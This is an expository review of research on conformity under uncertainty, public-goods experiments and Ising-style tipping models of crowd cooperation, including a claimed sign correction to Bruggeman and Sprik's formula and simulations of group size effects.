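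More recent experiments have the same limitation, because participants saw only one other person's estimate and so had no majority to follow. In two studies from 2025, *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* and *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex*, participants made an estimate, saw the other person's and could then revise their own. In both, they moved further towards the other person's estimate when their own information was uncertain. On average they moved only 37% of the way in the first study and 34% in the main online experiment of the second, so they still trusted themselves more than the other person.

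In *The role of emotion regulation in normative influence under uncertainty*, Bergquist and Ekelund (2025) asked 837 Americans to choose between two bottles of juice that differed only in a made-up code for the type of plastic. Half of the participants first read confusing technical information about plastics. Separately, half learned that most people in an earlier study had chosen a particular bottle. Of those who learned of the majority's choice, 57.9% picked that bottle, compared with 47.5% of those who didn't. Nearly all of the effect came from people who had read the technical information. Among the others, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

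These participants do not seem to have feared disapproval. Among those who knew the majority's choice, people who had read the technical information found knowing that choice more useful than people who had not (4.4 out of 7, against 3.5), but they did not expect significantly more disapproval for choosing differently. This fits conformity or learning from others better than obedience to a norm. However, a shift of ten percentage points in the choice of a bottle of juice is a much smaller effect, with much lower stakes, than most of a crowd joining a fight.

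Bergquist and Ekelund also describe evidence on bystanders, who may well lose something by helping. According to a meta-analysis they cite, other people's inaction influenced bystanders more when the situation was unclear, while obvious danger was more likely to prompt decisive action. They warn that comparisons of this kind can't establish causes. The finding supports the idea that unsure people follow their neighbours, and it comes from situations closer to a street confrontation than any estimation task. It also suggests that this tendency may be weaker in a brawl where people are already throwing punches, because the danger is clear even though the outcome is uncertain.

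### Two studies of costly cooperation

Bruggeman and his co-authors cite an experiment on costly cooperation by Wu, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2014), *The role of institutional incentives and the exemplar in promoting cooperation*, as support for conformity under uncertainty. *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes the design. Groups of four played a public-goods game for 50 rounds with the same partners. In each round they received 20 units of money, and the experimenters multiplied their contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally, so a contributor got back 0.4 of each unit contributed, as in the Zurich experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues.

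One set of groups played only this game. In the other nine versions, each round was followed by a second stage in which an institution rewarded a player, punished a player or did both, depending on what players had contributed. In some versions the reward or punishment was always 20 units, as much as a player received for the round. In others it rose from 16 to 25.6 units, or fell from 25.6 to 16, as the group contributed more.

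The ten versions vary the incentives but not how much people knew about their payoffs, so comparing them can't show whether uncertainty makes people conform. Players also have plenty of time to learn over fifty rounds with the same three partners. And if an institution picks out a player for reward or punishment based on contributions, the others have a financial reason to watch what everyone gives. Sudden confrontations between people who may never have met have none of these features.

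Van den Berg and Wenseleers (2018), in *Uncertainty about social interactions leads to the evolution of social heuristics*, used a computer simulation to vary what individuals knew about their payoffs. In each generation, 1,000 simulated individuals each met ten partners, one after another, and played ten rounds with each. In every round, an individual could give the partner a benefit of 2. The effect on the giver varied between pairings, from a loss of 3 to a gain of 1, with all values equally likely. In a quarter of pairings, the giver lost more than the partner gained. In half, the giver lost less than the partner gained, which created a true dilemma. In the remaining quarter, giving directly benefited the giver.

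Individuals inherited their strategies, and those with higher payoffs left more offspring. Some strategies depended on how costly giving appeared to be. Others, which the researchers called heuristics, were the same in every pairing, whatever the apparent cost. After 10,000 generations, 83.3% of individuals used heuristics when information about the cost was poor, compared with 10.3% when it was good. Cooperation was also higher with poor information, at 87% compared with 46%.

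These results support the idea that evolution can favour simple cooperative habits when payoffs are hard to judge. But the habits that evolved were not conformity, because individuals dealt with one partner at a time and had no majority to follow. The most common heuristic by far was "grim", which cooperates only if both partners cooperated in the previous round. The other common one was "tit for tat", which copies the partner's last move. Both almost always cooperated in the first round, whereas everyone in Bruggeman's model starts by defecting.

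This difference affects whether accidents can start cooperation. Suppose two grim players are both defecting and one cooperates by mistake. They have still not both cooperated, so each defects in the next round and the mistake has no lasting effect. Two tit-for-tat players would take turns cooperating and defecting until one of them made another mistake.

The high level of cooperation also depends on the mixture of situations. The average cost of giving was 1 and the average benefit was 2. When Van den Berg and Wenseleers fixed the cost at 1 in every pairing, about as much cooperation evolved as when individuals knew nothing about the cost. Individuals with no information seem to have evolved to suit the average situation. High cooperation did not evolve with fixed costs above about 1.2, so if giving cost more on average, a lack of information would probably favour a habit of defecting. The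 researchers expect the direction of the effect to depend on such details.

Together, these studies show that unsure people rely on others' judgement and that uncertainty can favour cooperative habits. None of them tests whether people who don't know their payoffs will join a majority that is contributing at a cost.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

People who don't know the payoffs can try something, see what they earn, and adjust, without copying anyone. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, argue that this is mostly what happens in public-goods experiments. Across the 237 games they compiled, with 17,940 participants, contributions started at an average of 49% of what people had and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round.

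On the usual explanation, conditional cooperators give less when others disappoint them. Burton-Chellew and West propose that many players start out confused about what pays and gradually learn that contributing loses money. To separate the explanations, they worked out how easily a player could learn this from their own earnings. Let *m* be the amount that a contributor gets back from each unit, which is *r*/*n* in the standard game. When *m* is below 1, a player's influence over their own payoff is

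(1 − *m*) / [(1 − *m*) + *m*(*n* − 1)]

The numerator is the most a player can lose by contributing, and the denominator adds the most they can gain from everyone else's contributions. In the five-person game with *r* = 3, *m* is 0.6 and influence is 0.4/2.8, or about 14%. Contributing always lowers a player's payoff by 0.4, but they may not notice because the other four can raise it by as much as 2.4.

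If people learn from their earnings, contributions should fall faster when influence is high. Burton-Chellew and West first checked that people can learn this way. They had 216 participants put coins into a virtual "black box" for 16 rounds, without telling them they were playing a public-goods game with other people. Contributions fell from 46% to 15% where influence was 43%, but finished just above 50% where it was 11% or 12%.

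The 237 published games followed the same pattern, with contributions declining faster where players had more influence. Influence mattered less when players could see how much others in their group had earned, presumably because they could learn from other people's results. Explanations based on fairness or benefit to the group didn't fit the data as well. Burton-Chellew and West also looked at ten games in which contributing everything was best for both the individual and the group. Players in these games gave 66% on average at the start, and contributions rose faster where players had more influence.

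The main objection to the argument from uncertainty is that thousands of people who seem not to have understood their payoffs eventually did what paid best for them, even though it was bad for their group. The evidence against conformity is less direct. Players in the black box could not see anyone else's choices, so they could not have followed a majority. The comparison of published games used group averages, which can hide individuals who copied their neighbours.

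Consistent with Bruggeman's argument, Nax (2015) reports in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* that conditional cooperation disappears when the consequences of cooperating are made clearer. If so, people match what others give mainly while they are unsure how giving will affect them. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, likewise found that people in a competitive setting became less cooperative in the long run when they had information about their own payoffs.

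Bruggeman's side can also reply that a one-off emergency gives people no time to learn. At the average rate of decline, a group that starts by contributing 49% would still contribute 37% after five more rounds, and a street fight may end before anyone gets a second try. Burton-Chellew and West themselves suggest that people in unfamiliar situations may respond intuitively at first and learn by trial and error later.

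The reply explains why people in an emergency won't yet have learned to free ride, but it doesn't show that they will conform instead. In most laboratory games, players give about half of what they have in their first contribution, before they have seen what anyone else does. Their intuitive response therefore can't be conformity to a majority. It also differs sharply from the starting point of Bruggeman's model, in which nobody is cooperating.

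The reply also narrows the range of events the model can explain. Leipzig's demonstrators could return every Monday, and rival football fans may meet several times a season. Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak accept that people who often face similar situations will learn, and that some will start exploiting the rest of the group. They add that people learn more easily in small groups, where each person has more influence over their own payoff. That is true if *m* stays the same as the group grows. If *r* stays at 3 instead, influence rises from 14% in a group of five to 25% in a group of a thousand, because each contribution is shared among so many people that almost none of it returns to the contributor. The argument from uncertainty is therefore more convincing for passers-by at an accident than for fans who have fought each other before, whatever the size of the crowd.

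## How turmoil can tip a group of conformists into cooperation

Suppose people in a sudden confrontation follow those around them. If nobody is cooperating yet, conformity gives everyone a reason not to start. To explain how such a group might still begin to cooperate, Bruggeman and colleagues borrow the Ising model of magnets from physics, in which atoms that point up or down tend to align with their neighbours while noise from heat disturbs them. In their version, the atoms are replaced by people who cooperate or defect, and the noise comes from turmoil, meaning agitating events such as threats, rumours or violence.

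### From magnets to strikes

*Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model* (Mullick and Sen, 2025) traces the Ising model to Wilhelm Lenz, who formulated it in 1920, and Ernst Ising, who solved a one-dimensional version in 1925. In 1944 Lars Onsager proved that the two-dimensional version has a critical temperature. Below this temperature most units point the same way, and above it they have no common direction.

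Physicists began to apply the model to people in the 1970s. In *The statistical description of polarization phenomena in society* (1971), Weidlich adapted models of interacting magnetic units to describe people who influence one another's decisions. Galam, Gefen and Shapir (1982), in *Sociophysics*, modelled a strike in a large factory. Each worker's output ranges from −1 (on strike) to +1 (working at full capacity), and workers are dissatisfied when their output differs from their coworkers'. Better pay pushes everyone towards working.

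If workers influence one another strongly enough, they can either work or strike at the same level of pay, depending on what happened before. They may keep working even after pay falls to a level at which a strike would suit them better. They strike when pay falls further or when a small group calls for a strike. Ending the strike then takes higher pay than would have reliably prevented it.

The idea was not popular with other physicists. Galam recalls in a memoir, also called *Sociophysics*, that the chairman of the physics department at Tel Aviv University locked away the typed manuscript to protect the department's reputation. A tenured professor had to take responsibility for it before the three could send it to the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*. Bruggeman, Sprik and Quax published their own model in the same journal almost forty years later.

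Researchers have since used Ising models for elections, stock-market crashes, segregation and the spread of languages. Bruggeman and his colleagues changed the model by scoring the two behaviours unequally and using noise as the initial trigger. In the strike model, a small group can tip the factory, but the model doesn't explain why that group acts.

### Dissatisfaction

Each person *i* has a score *S*ᵢ, which is *C* if they cooperate and −*D* if they defect. Both *C* and *D* are positive, and *C* is larger because people are supposed to think the public good worth having. The usual values are *C* = 1 and *D* = ½. The number *a*ᵢⱼ is the share of *i*'s attention that goes to person *j*. Someone who watches four people equally gives each of them ¼, and everyone's shares add up to 1. People therefore respond to the proportion of their neighbours who cooperate and not to the number. The dissatisfaction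 of the whole group is

*H* = −Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*S*ᵢ*S*ⱼ

where the sum runs over every pair of different people, counted from both sides. If two people behave alike, the product of their scores is positive and the minus sign turns it into lower dissatisfaction. The product is 1 for two cooperators, ¼ for two defectors and −½ for one of each. Agreement is always better than disagreement, and agreement on cooperating is better than agreement on defecting.

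Money does not appear in this formula. Bruggeman and colleagues also define payoffs, modelled on those of the standard public-goods game, but they use them only to interpret the two behaviours. What drives people's choices is *H*. For five people who all watch one another, it takes these values:

| Number of cooperators | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfaction *H* | −1.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 | −0.125 | −2 | −5 |

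The group would be most satisfied if everyone cooperated, but everyone starts by defecting. The first two people to switch to cooperating each make the group less satisfied, and every switch after that makes it more satisfied. On a graph of dissatisfaction, universal defection is a shallow valley, universal cooperation is a much deeper one, and a hill stands between them.

### Accidents

The researchers simulate people's decisions with the Metropolis algorithm, a standard procedure in physics. A computer picks one person at random and works out what *H* would be if that person switched behaviour. If *H* would fall, the person switches. If *H* would rise, the person usually stays put but sometimes switches anyway, with probability

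exp(−(rise in *H*)/*T*)

where *T* is the level of turmoil. A switch that raises *H* by exactly *T* goes ahead 37% of the time, and one that raises it by three times *T* goes ahead 5% of the time. The computer then picks another person, and repeats this a great many times so that the group can settle. In their later work on street fights, Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak then raise *T* by 0.01 and start again.

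Without turmoil, nobody makes a switch that raises *H*, so a group of defectors never changes. With turmoil, people occasionally cooperate even when nobody near them does. Game theorists call this a "trembling hand", meaning that a player occasionally takes an action by accident that they wouldn't normally choose.

A lone cooperator in the group of five will probably go back to defecting, because the simulation always accepts a switch that lowers *H*, as this one does. If a second person cooperates by accident before that happens, *H* is at its peak, and a switch in either direction lowers it. Three of the five people could now join and only two could drop out, so the odds are three to two that the group gains a third cooperator. After that, the remaining defectors join as soon as their turn comes, and nobody drops out except by accident.

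Bruggeman and Sprik write that below a critical level of turmoil, the chance of tipping into cooperation in a finite number of steps is zero. Strictly, this can be true only of an infinitely large group. A group of five needs only two well-timed accidents to tip, and these will eventually happen at any level of turmoil above zero. For a small group, critical turmoil is therefore the level at which tipping becomes likely within the time available.

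### From the Ising rule to a threshold

A mean-field calculation gives exact figures for a very large group. It assumes that everyone responds to the group's average instead of to particular neighbours. Let *x* be the share of people who cooperate. The average score is then

*M* = *Cx* − *D*(1 − *x*) = (*C* + *D*)*x* − *D*

Someone facing this average has a dissatisfaction of −*CM* if they cooperate and *DM* if they defect. In an Ising model, the relative chance of each behaviour is exp(−dissatisfaction/*T*), so the odds of cooperating are exp(*CM*/*T*) to exp(−*DM*/*T*). The probability of cooperating is therefore

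1 / (1 + exp(−(*C* + *D*)*M*/*T*))

Replacing *M* with its value in terms of *x* gives

*P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*C* + *D*)²(*x* − *D*/(*C* + *D*))/*T*))

A person will probably cooperate if the share of cooperators, *x*, is above *D*/(*C* + *D*), and probably defect if it is below. As turmoil approaches zero, the choice becomes certain and follows a threshold rule of the kind Granovetter studied. Everyone has the same threshold, *D*/(*C* + *D*), which is one third when *C* = 1 and *D* = ½.

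If *C* and *D* were equal, the threshold would be one half and people would follow the majority. With the usual values, they tend to cooperate even when only 40% of the group does.

The table gives the chance that a person cooperates, with *C* = 1 and *D* = ½.

| Share of others cooperating | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No turmoil | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| *T* = 0.1 | 0.1% | 5% | 82% | 99.8% |
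| *T* = 0.24 | 4% | 22% | 65% | 92% |
| *T* = 1 | 32% | 43% | 54% | 65% |

The formula can also be read in terms close to Granovetter's model, as if each person drew a new threshold before every decision. These thresholds come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on one third, with a spread proportional to *T*. Some people draw thresholds below zero and cooperate whatever the others do, so turmoil in effect creates the instigators that Granovetter had to assume.

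Granovetter's normally distributed crowd, with an average threshold of 25 out of 100, tipped at a standard deviation of about 12.2. If *C* and *D* are set to give the same average threshold, the Ising formula gives a tipping point of 12.6, slightly different because its bell curve has a slightly different shape. Raising turmoil and adding variety to people's thresholds have almost the same effect on total participation.

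In Granovetter's model each person keeps the same threshold, whereas in the Ising model thresholds change at random with every decision. Physicists call fixed differences "quenched" and changing ones "annealed". *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (Jędrzejewski and Mendes, 2026) reviews models in which this choice alters how a group behaves and others in which it makes no difference. Here it doesn't affect the average turnout of a large group, provided that people with fixed thresholds can also drop out again, because each person's next action depends only on their threshold and on how many others are cooperating. Turnout figures therefore can't show whether a crowd tipped because people became agitated or because their thresholds varied widely to begin with. Observing who goes first on several occasions would be more informative, since fixed thresholds would produce the same leaders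 each time, while random changes would produce different ones.

The formula also does not settle whether people calculate. According to Mullick and Sen, the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf assumed that people choose what is best for them, added a random element to their preferences, and arrived at essentially the same mathematics. Bruggeman and colleagues present their model as free of assumptions about rationality. That fairly describes their interpretation of the equation, but the equation would fit calculating people with randomly varying preferences equally well.

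### Finding the critical turmoil

A large group settles when the share of people cooperating equals the share the rule prescribes, so that *x* = *P*(*x*). Bruggeman and colleagues write the same condition in terms of the average score:

*M* = *S*₀ + Δ tanh(Δ*M*/*T*)

Here *S*₀ = (*C* − *D*)/2 measures how far the scores lean towards cooperation, and Δ = (*C* + *D*)/2 is half the distance between them. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. With *C* = 1 and *D* = ½, *S*₀ is 0.25 and Δ is 0.75. Bruggeman and his co-authors interpret a higher *S*₀ as a stronger interest in the public good or, in a protest, deeper grievances. They also show that unequal scores are equivalent to equal scores plus a constant push towards cooperation, much like the effect of pay in the strike model.

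At low turmoil the equation has three solutions. Two are stable, one with very few cooperators and one with nearly everybody cooperating. The third lies between them and is unstable. If the share of cooperators is a little below it, cooperation falls to the low stable level, and if it is a little above, cooperation rises to the high one.

| Turmoil *T* | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
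|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stable share | 0.1% | 3% | 7% | none | none | none | none |
| Unstable share | 29% | 22% | 17% | none | none | none | none |
| High stable share | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 94% | 69% | 56% |

As turmoil rises, the low share creeps up and the unstable share comes down to meet it. When they meet, both disappear, and the group has nowhere to settle except at the top. (The paper describes the two stable solutions as merging, but the high one is still there afterwards.)

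At the meeting point, one more cooperator in the group brings in exactly one more, on average, so the slope of *P*(*x*) is 1. This gives

*Tc* = (*C* + *D*)²*x*(1 − *x*)

Together with *x* = *P*(*x*) and the usual values of *C* and *D*, this condition gives *x* = 0.122 and *Tc* = 2.25 × 0.122 × 0.878 = 0.241. At the tip, cooperation rises from about 12% of the group to more than 99%.

At critical turmoil, about 4% of people would cooperate by accident even if they saw nobody else cooperating. The remaining 8 percentage points of that 12% are people who became a little more likely to join because they saw others cooperate.

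Tipping into cooperation can take many rounds. Suppose everyone starts out defecting and all reconsider at once in each round. At a turmoil of 0.23, the share of cooperators rises to 7% and stops. At 0.25, it is 5% after one round, 11% after five, 15% after ten and 26% after fifteen, but over 99% by the twentieth.

If turmoil keeps rising after the group has tipped into cooperation, cooperation declines. The share of cooperators is 94% at a turmoil of 0.5 and 56% at 2, and it falls further towards one half, where people choose at random. Bruggeman and colleagues leave open whether real cooperation would collapse completely at that point.

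A group of defectors needs turmoil to start cooperating but not to continue, because the high solution also exists at every lower level of turmoil. In the model, cooperation would then continue forever, so ending it requires an outside assumption that people achieve their goal or get tired, or that somebody intervenes.

The group can also tip into cooperation when turmoil is below the critical level, if something else adds enough cooperators. At a turmoil of 0.20, only 3% cooperate, but if activists arrived and raised the share above 22%, nearly everyone would soon be cooperating. The critical mass is therefore 22% at that level of turmoil, compared with one third when there is no turmoil and 12% at the critical level.

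### A wrong sign in the published formula

The paper's own formula for the number of defectors at the tip gives a very different answer, because one of its signs is wrong. The mistake is in equation 15, and equations 13 and 14 are enough to show it. Let *pc* be the share of defectors at the tip and *Mc* the average score there. Equation 13 states that the average score is made up of the defectors' scores and the cooperators' scores:

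*Mc* = *pc*(*S*₀ − Δ) + (1 − *pc*)(*S*₀ + Δ)

Multiplying out the brackets leaves

*Mc* = *S*₀ + Δ − 2Δ*pc*

and solving for *pc* gives

*pc* = ½ + *S*₀/(2Δ) − *Mc*/(2Δ)

Equation 14 gives *Mc*/Δ = −cosh⁻¹(γ)/γ², where γ = √(Δ²/*Tc*) and cosh⁻¹ is the inverse hyperbolic cosine. Substituting this produces

*pc* = ½ + *S*₀/(2Δ) + ½cosh⁻¹(γ)/γ²

In Equation 15, −*S*₀/(2Δ) should be +*S*₀/(2Δ). The error appears in both the journal and the January 2020 preprint. In the worked example, *S*₀/(2Δ) is 0.167 and the last term is 0.211. The corrected share of defectors is therefore 0.5 + 0.167 + 0.211, or 88%, which agrees with the 12% of cooperators found above. The printed formula gives 0.5 − 0.167 + 0.211, or 54%.

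A later formula from the same research supports the correction. In the supplement to their study of street fights, Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak calculate the share of cooperators as (*M* + *D*)/(*C* + *D*). At the tipping point *M* is −0.317, so the share is 0.183/1.5, or 12%. The printed figure of 46% would also not be stable, because if 46% of the group cooperated at critical turmoil, the rule would raise the share to 76% in the next round.

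The sign matters most for what happens when people care more about the public good. The table keeps Δ at 0.75 and varies *S*₀.

| Interest in the public good, *S*₀ | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold without turmoil | 43% | 33% | 17% |
| Critical turmoil | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Defectors at the tip, as printed | 65% | 54% | 29% |
| Defectors at the tip, corrected | 79% | 88% | 96% |
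| Critical mass at the tip, corrected | 21% | 12% | 4% |

The paper's text, like its printed formula, has the proportion of defectors at the tip decreasing as interest grows. That would mean a keener group needs a larger critical mass. In the right-hand column, 71% of the group would have to be cooperating before it tipped, although each person's threshold is only 17%. With the sign corrected, a keener group needs both a smaller critical mass and less turmoil.

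The critical turmoil comes from a separate equation, so the correction does not affect it. The correction also fits the paper's argument that a few accidental cooperators can set off a cascade, because 12% could be called a few, unlike 46%.

### What turmoil stands for

Bruggeman and colleagues describe turmoil as the start of a causal chain. Events such as fires, provocations, violence and rumours arouse people and expose them to information that is false, ambiguous, exaggerated or irrelevant. The arousal and bad information then make some people change their behaviour by accident. Their examples include the Tunisian street vendor's protest and the 2011 revolts in Egypt and Syria, where rumours about neighbouring countries agitated protesters. They suggest that autocrats tighten control of the media partly to keep turmoil down. But some movements create turmoil themselves by posting messages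 online increasingly often.

According to Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak, threats cause people to produce the hormones norepinephrine and cortisol, which linger, so the effects of several provocations probably add up.

The equation covers only the last step in the process. *T* sets how often people depart from their rule but not in which direction, so turmoil can make a cooperator defect or a defector cooperate. A group of defectors moves towards cooperation because its few accidental cooperators influence others and because the scores favour cooperation.

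Joining in becomes more attractive if a regime loses its army or a fighter's opponent falls over. The model treats this change in what people stand to gain as a change in *S*₀, the interest in cooperating, rather than in *T*. The table above indicates how large the effect could be. At a turmoil of 0.1, a group with an *S*₀ of 0.25 stays at 0.1% cooperation. If news of the regime's weakness raised *S*₀ to 0.50, critical turmoil would drop to 0.09 and the group would tip without becoming any more agitated.

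Bruggeman and his co-authors separate noise from what they call a stable bias, such as a regime's ideology, and they expect organised groups to be the ones that respond to stable signals. But in the 2021 paper they treat an opponent's weakness as a source of noise, because weakness "gives off noisy signals that they might be overcome". The study of street fights goes further and defines turmoil as either threat or opportunity, so an opponent's stumble counts as turmoil. A stumble may excite people, but it also gives potential attackers an opportunity. If a fight follows, a measure that combines the two effects can't show whether the attackers acted by accident or took their chance.

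Their wording sometimes blurs the same distinction. They write that with a higher *S*₀, "less agitation is required to motivate defectors to cooperate", and that extreme turmoil becomes more confusing than motivating. But in the equation, a higher *T* makes people less predictable without making them keener to fight.

People also become less conformist as turmoil rises. In the table of probabilities, an increase in cooperating neighbours from 20% to 40% raises a person's chance of cooperating by 77 percentage points when turmoil is 0.1, but by only 11 points when it is 1. Galam and colleagues interpreted *T* similarly, calling 1/*T* "social permeability", a person's readiness to respond to the social atmosphere. When *T* is high, the workers in their factory take little notice of one another.

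This is a problem for the argument that people rely more on those around them when a situation is confusing. If turmoil creates the uncertainty, it should strengthen conformity, whereas a higher *T* weakens it. The two effects could cancel out, because in Galam and colleagues' model only the ratio of *T* to *J*, the strength of people's influence on one another, determines whether the factory behaves as a collective. If a riot doubled both people's errors and their attention to their neighbours, the ratio would stay the same and a group of defectors would keep defecting. Turmoil tips the group only if it increases error proportionally more than it increases conformity, and none of the copying experiments described earlier measured whether it does.

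One number can represent both agitation and error if agitated people make more mistakes but don't change in any other way. That may be a reasonable approximation for a scuffle that lasts a few seconds. For a revolt, in which news, fear and hope all change over several days, it would be safer to let interest, conformity and error vary separately, though the model would be more complex.

Whichever version researchers use, they need to measure turmoil independently of its supposed effects. If they inferred the level of turmoil from whether a group had started to cooperate, the theory would fit every case, as Granovetter's thresholds do when researchers work them out after the event. Bruggeman and Sprik suggest measuring heart rates, or the speed at which new information arrives. Heart rate measures arousal, not error, so researchers would still have to show how the two are related. Bruggeman,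 Weenink and Mak concede that a proper scale is "exceedingly difficult" to develop, because a killing in the family and a shove in the street have such different effects.

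## How group size and network shape change the tipping point

Unlike the group in the mean-field calculation, real groups are finite, and their members usually watch only some of the others. Two simulation studies from 2020 looked at opposite sides of the tipping point, so their findings on group size are compatible even though they seem to conflict. Bruggeman and Sprik found that small groups tip into cooperation at lower turmoil than large ones. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that noise mobilises large groups far more than small ones.

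### Two simulations

Bruggeman and Sprik used their Ising model with *C* = 1 and *D* = ½. In one set of simulations, they varied the number of people while keeping 80% of all possible pairs able to see each other. Critical turmoil rose with group size, most steeply among the smallest groups.

In another set, they divided 100 people into ten cliques of ten. Everyone in a clique watched everyone else in it and nobody outside. They then rewired the network by reattaching some of the ties to people chosen at random. Critical turmoil rose as the cliques dissolved into one random network, and the first few rewired ties made the most difference. Removing ties lowered critical turmoil, but only slightly and not consistently. It made no difference whether everyone had a similar number of ties or a few people had very many.

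Cliques may affect the tipping point largely because they are small groups. Ten separate cliques can each tip without the others, and rewiring gradually merges them into one group of a hundred.

Macy and Evtushenko started from Granovetter's normally distributed crowd, with an average threshold of 25% and a spread of 12.2%, where a large crowd is on the verge of tipping. They replaced his strict rule with a probability. If *θ* is a person's threshold and *L* is the percentage of the group who took part in the previous round, the person takes part with probability

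1 / (1 + exp(*m*(*θ* − *L*)))

A smaller *m* means more noise. At *m* = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 25% has a 0.7% chance of taking part when nobody else does, a 27% chance when 20% do and a 73% chance when 30% do. People can also drop out after joining. The simulation covered 100 groups of each size for 100 rounds.

| Group size | Average participation without noise | Result with noise |
|---|---|---|
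| 10 | 8% | Groups still differed widely after 100 rounds |
| 100 | 25% | Everyone took part by about round 25 |
| 1,000 | 26% | Everyone took part by about round 10 |

Without noise, individual groups had more extreme outcomes than the averages show. Nearly everyone took part in a quarter of the groups of 100, while the other groups stalled. Noise removed this variation in the larger groups but not in the groups of ten, where the standard deviation of final turnout was 21 percentage points with noise and 27 without.

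Macy and Evtushenko give two reasons why collective action is more likely to stall in a small group. Ten people drawn at random are more likely than a thousand to leave a wide gap in the sequence of thresholds, for example because none of them has a low one. A small group also has fewer accidental participants to bridge the gap.

Random behaviour by individuals can, paradoxically, make the group more predictable, but it doesn't always raise turnout. One test added this noise to Granovetter's evenly spaced crowd, with one threshold missing at random. Without noise, the riot stops wherever the missing person should have been, so it can end at any size. With noise, the outcomes bunched around half the crowd, and average turnout was slightly lower.

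### When noise leaves a group stuck

The advantage of large groups depends on how close they already were to tipping. Noise acts like extra variety in people's thresholds. The logistic noise in Macy and Evtushenko's formula has a standard deviation of π/(*m*√3), which is 9.1 percentage points when *m* is 0.2. The variances of independent sources add, so a group whose thresholds have the critical spread of 12.2 points has an effective spread of √(12.2² + 9.1²), or 15.2 points. This is well above the critical value, so the group can no longer settle at a low level of participation.

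If the combined thresholds follow a normal distribution, average participation in a very large group rises from 0 to 96% in six rounds, passing through 5%, 9%, 15%, 26% and 52%. Participation in a group of a thousand stays close to this average, but in a group of ten it can be far above or below it.

With the same noise, small groups would be more likely to tip than large ones if people were more alike. With a spread of 5 instead of 12.2, the effective spread is 10.4, below the critical value. A large group then settles at about 1.4% participation and tips only if something pushes it above about 15%. In a crowd of a thousand, about 14 people take part when about 150 are needed, and a random fluctuation that large will practically never happen. In a group of ten, two people are enough to pass 15%. Each person has about a 1% chance of joining in any round when nobody else has, so two will sooner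 or later take part at the same time.

Macy and Evtushenko varied the average and spread of thresholds in groups of 100 and found that some groups that reliably failed without noise occasionally succeeded with it. They call this spontaneous instigation and suggest it as an explanation for surprises such as the Arab Spring.

Bruggeman and Sprik's groups are in this position whenever turmoil is below critical, and they can leave it only if their dissatisfaction, *H*, first rises. The table shows how much *H* must rise when everyone watches everyone else.

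| People in the group | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the hill in *H* | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 25.5 |
| Cooperators needed to reach the top | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 33 |

The first person to cooperate by accident raises *H* by 1.5, whatever the size of the group. That is enough to reach the tipping point in a pair, but in a group of twenty, six more people have to cooperate before joining becomes attractive to the rest. The first cooperators are likely to go back to defecting before that happens.

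### How long the group has

Montanari and Saberi (2008) proved in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* that when noise is low, the time a group takes to cross such a hill grows exponentially with the hill's height divided by the noise. At higher noise, group size also affects the crossing time, because a larger group has more ways to produce the accidents it needs. There are 10 possible pairs of accidental cooperators in a group of five and 190 in a group of twenty.

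Both influences matter if one follows the Metropolis rule step by step. The next table shows the average number of decisions each person makes before more than half the group cooperates, again with everyone watching everyone else.

| Turmoil | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 75 | 180 | 1,600 | never |
| 0.20 | 19 | 24 | 43 | never |
| 0.25 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 14 |

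These levels of turmoil are on the scale of the mean-field calculation, where critical turmoil is 0.24. (*H* counts each pair of people twice, so the Metropolis rule needs a *T* twice as high to produce the same noise. Bruggeman and Sprik's published values may be on a different scale again.)

At a turmoil of 0.25, which is above the critical level, group size makes little difference. Below the critical level, size matters more as turmoil falls. A group of 100 would need roughly 3,000 decisions per person to tip at 0.20 and about a hundred billion at 0.15, so at 0.15 it will in effect never tip.

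A small group's critical turmoil also depends on the time available. If a confrontation lasts long enough for each person to make 100 decisions, a group of five will usually tip at a turmoil of 0.15, but a group of twenty will usually need closer to 0.20. With 5,000 decisions each, the group of twenty would usually tip at 0.15 too, so its critical turmoil would appear lower to someone who observed it for longer.

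Bruggeman and Sprik say only that they ran a large number of steps, and suggest that future studies examine how many steps different networks need. It is also unclear how to convert steps into seconds. Until someone estimates how often people in a brawl reconsider what they are doing, the model can predict that small groups tip more readily, but not how small they must be. Bruggeman and Sprik see support for the prediction about small groups in findings that small subgroups commit most of the violence in group confrontations.

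Both studies also treat thresholds as shares of the group. Someone who waits for 25 people in a crowd of 100 waits for 250 in a crowd of 1,000. This makes sense if people who hold back also exert influence, for instance by disapproving of those who take part. But a person may care only about the number who have joined, perhaps because 25 companions are enough to hide among. Larger groups would then have a clear advantage. If 1% of people join by accident, a crowd of 1,000 produces about ten participants and a crowd of 100 about one. Macy and Evtushenko point out that large groups would have succeeded trivially if the average threshold had stayed at 25 people.

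### Watching only the people nearby

Members of a large crowd may behave as if they were in a small group if each watches only a few others. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied games in which people do best by matching one another, though they occasionally experiment. If anyone in a large population may meet anyone else, its initial behaviour largely determines its later behaviour. Experiments are more likely to decide the outcome within a reasonable time when people interact only with a few neighbours.

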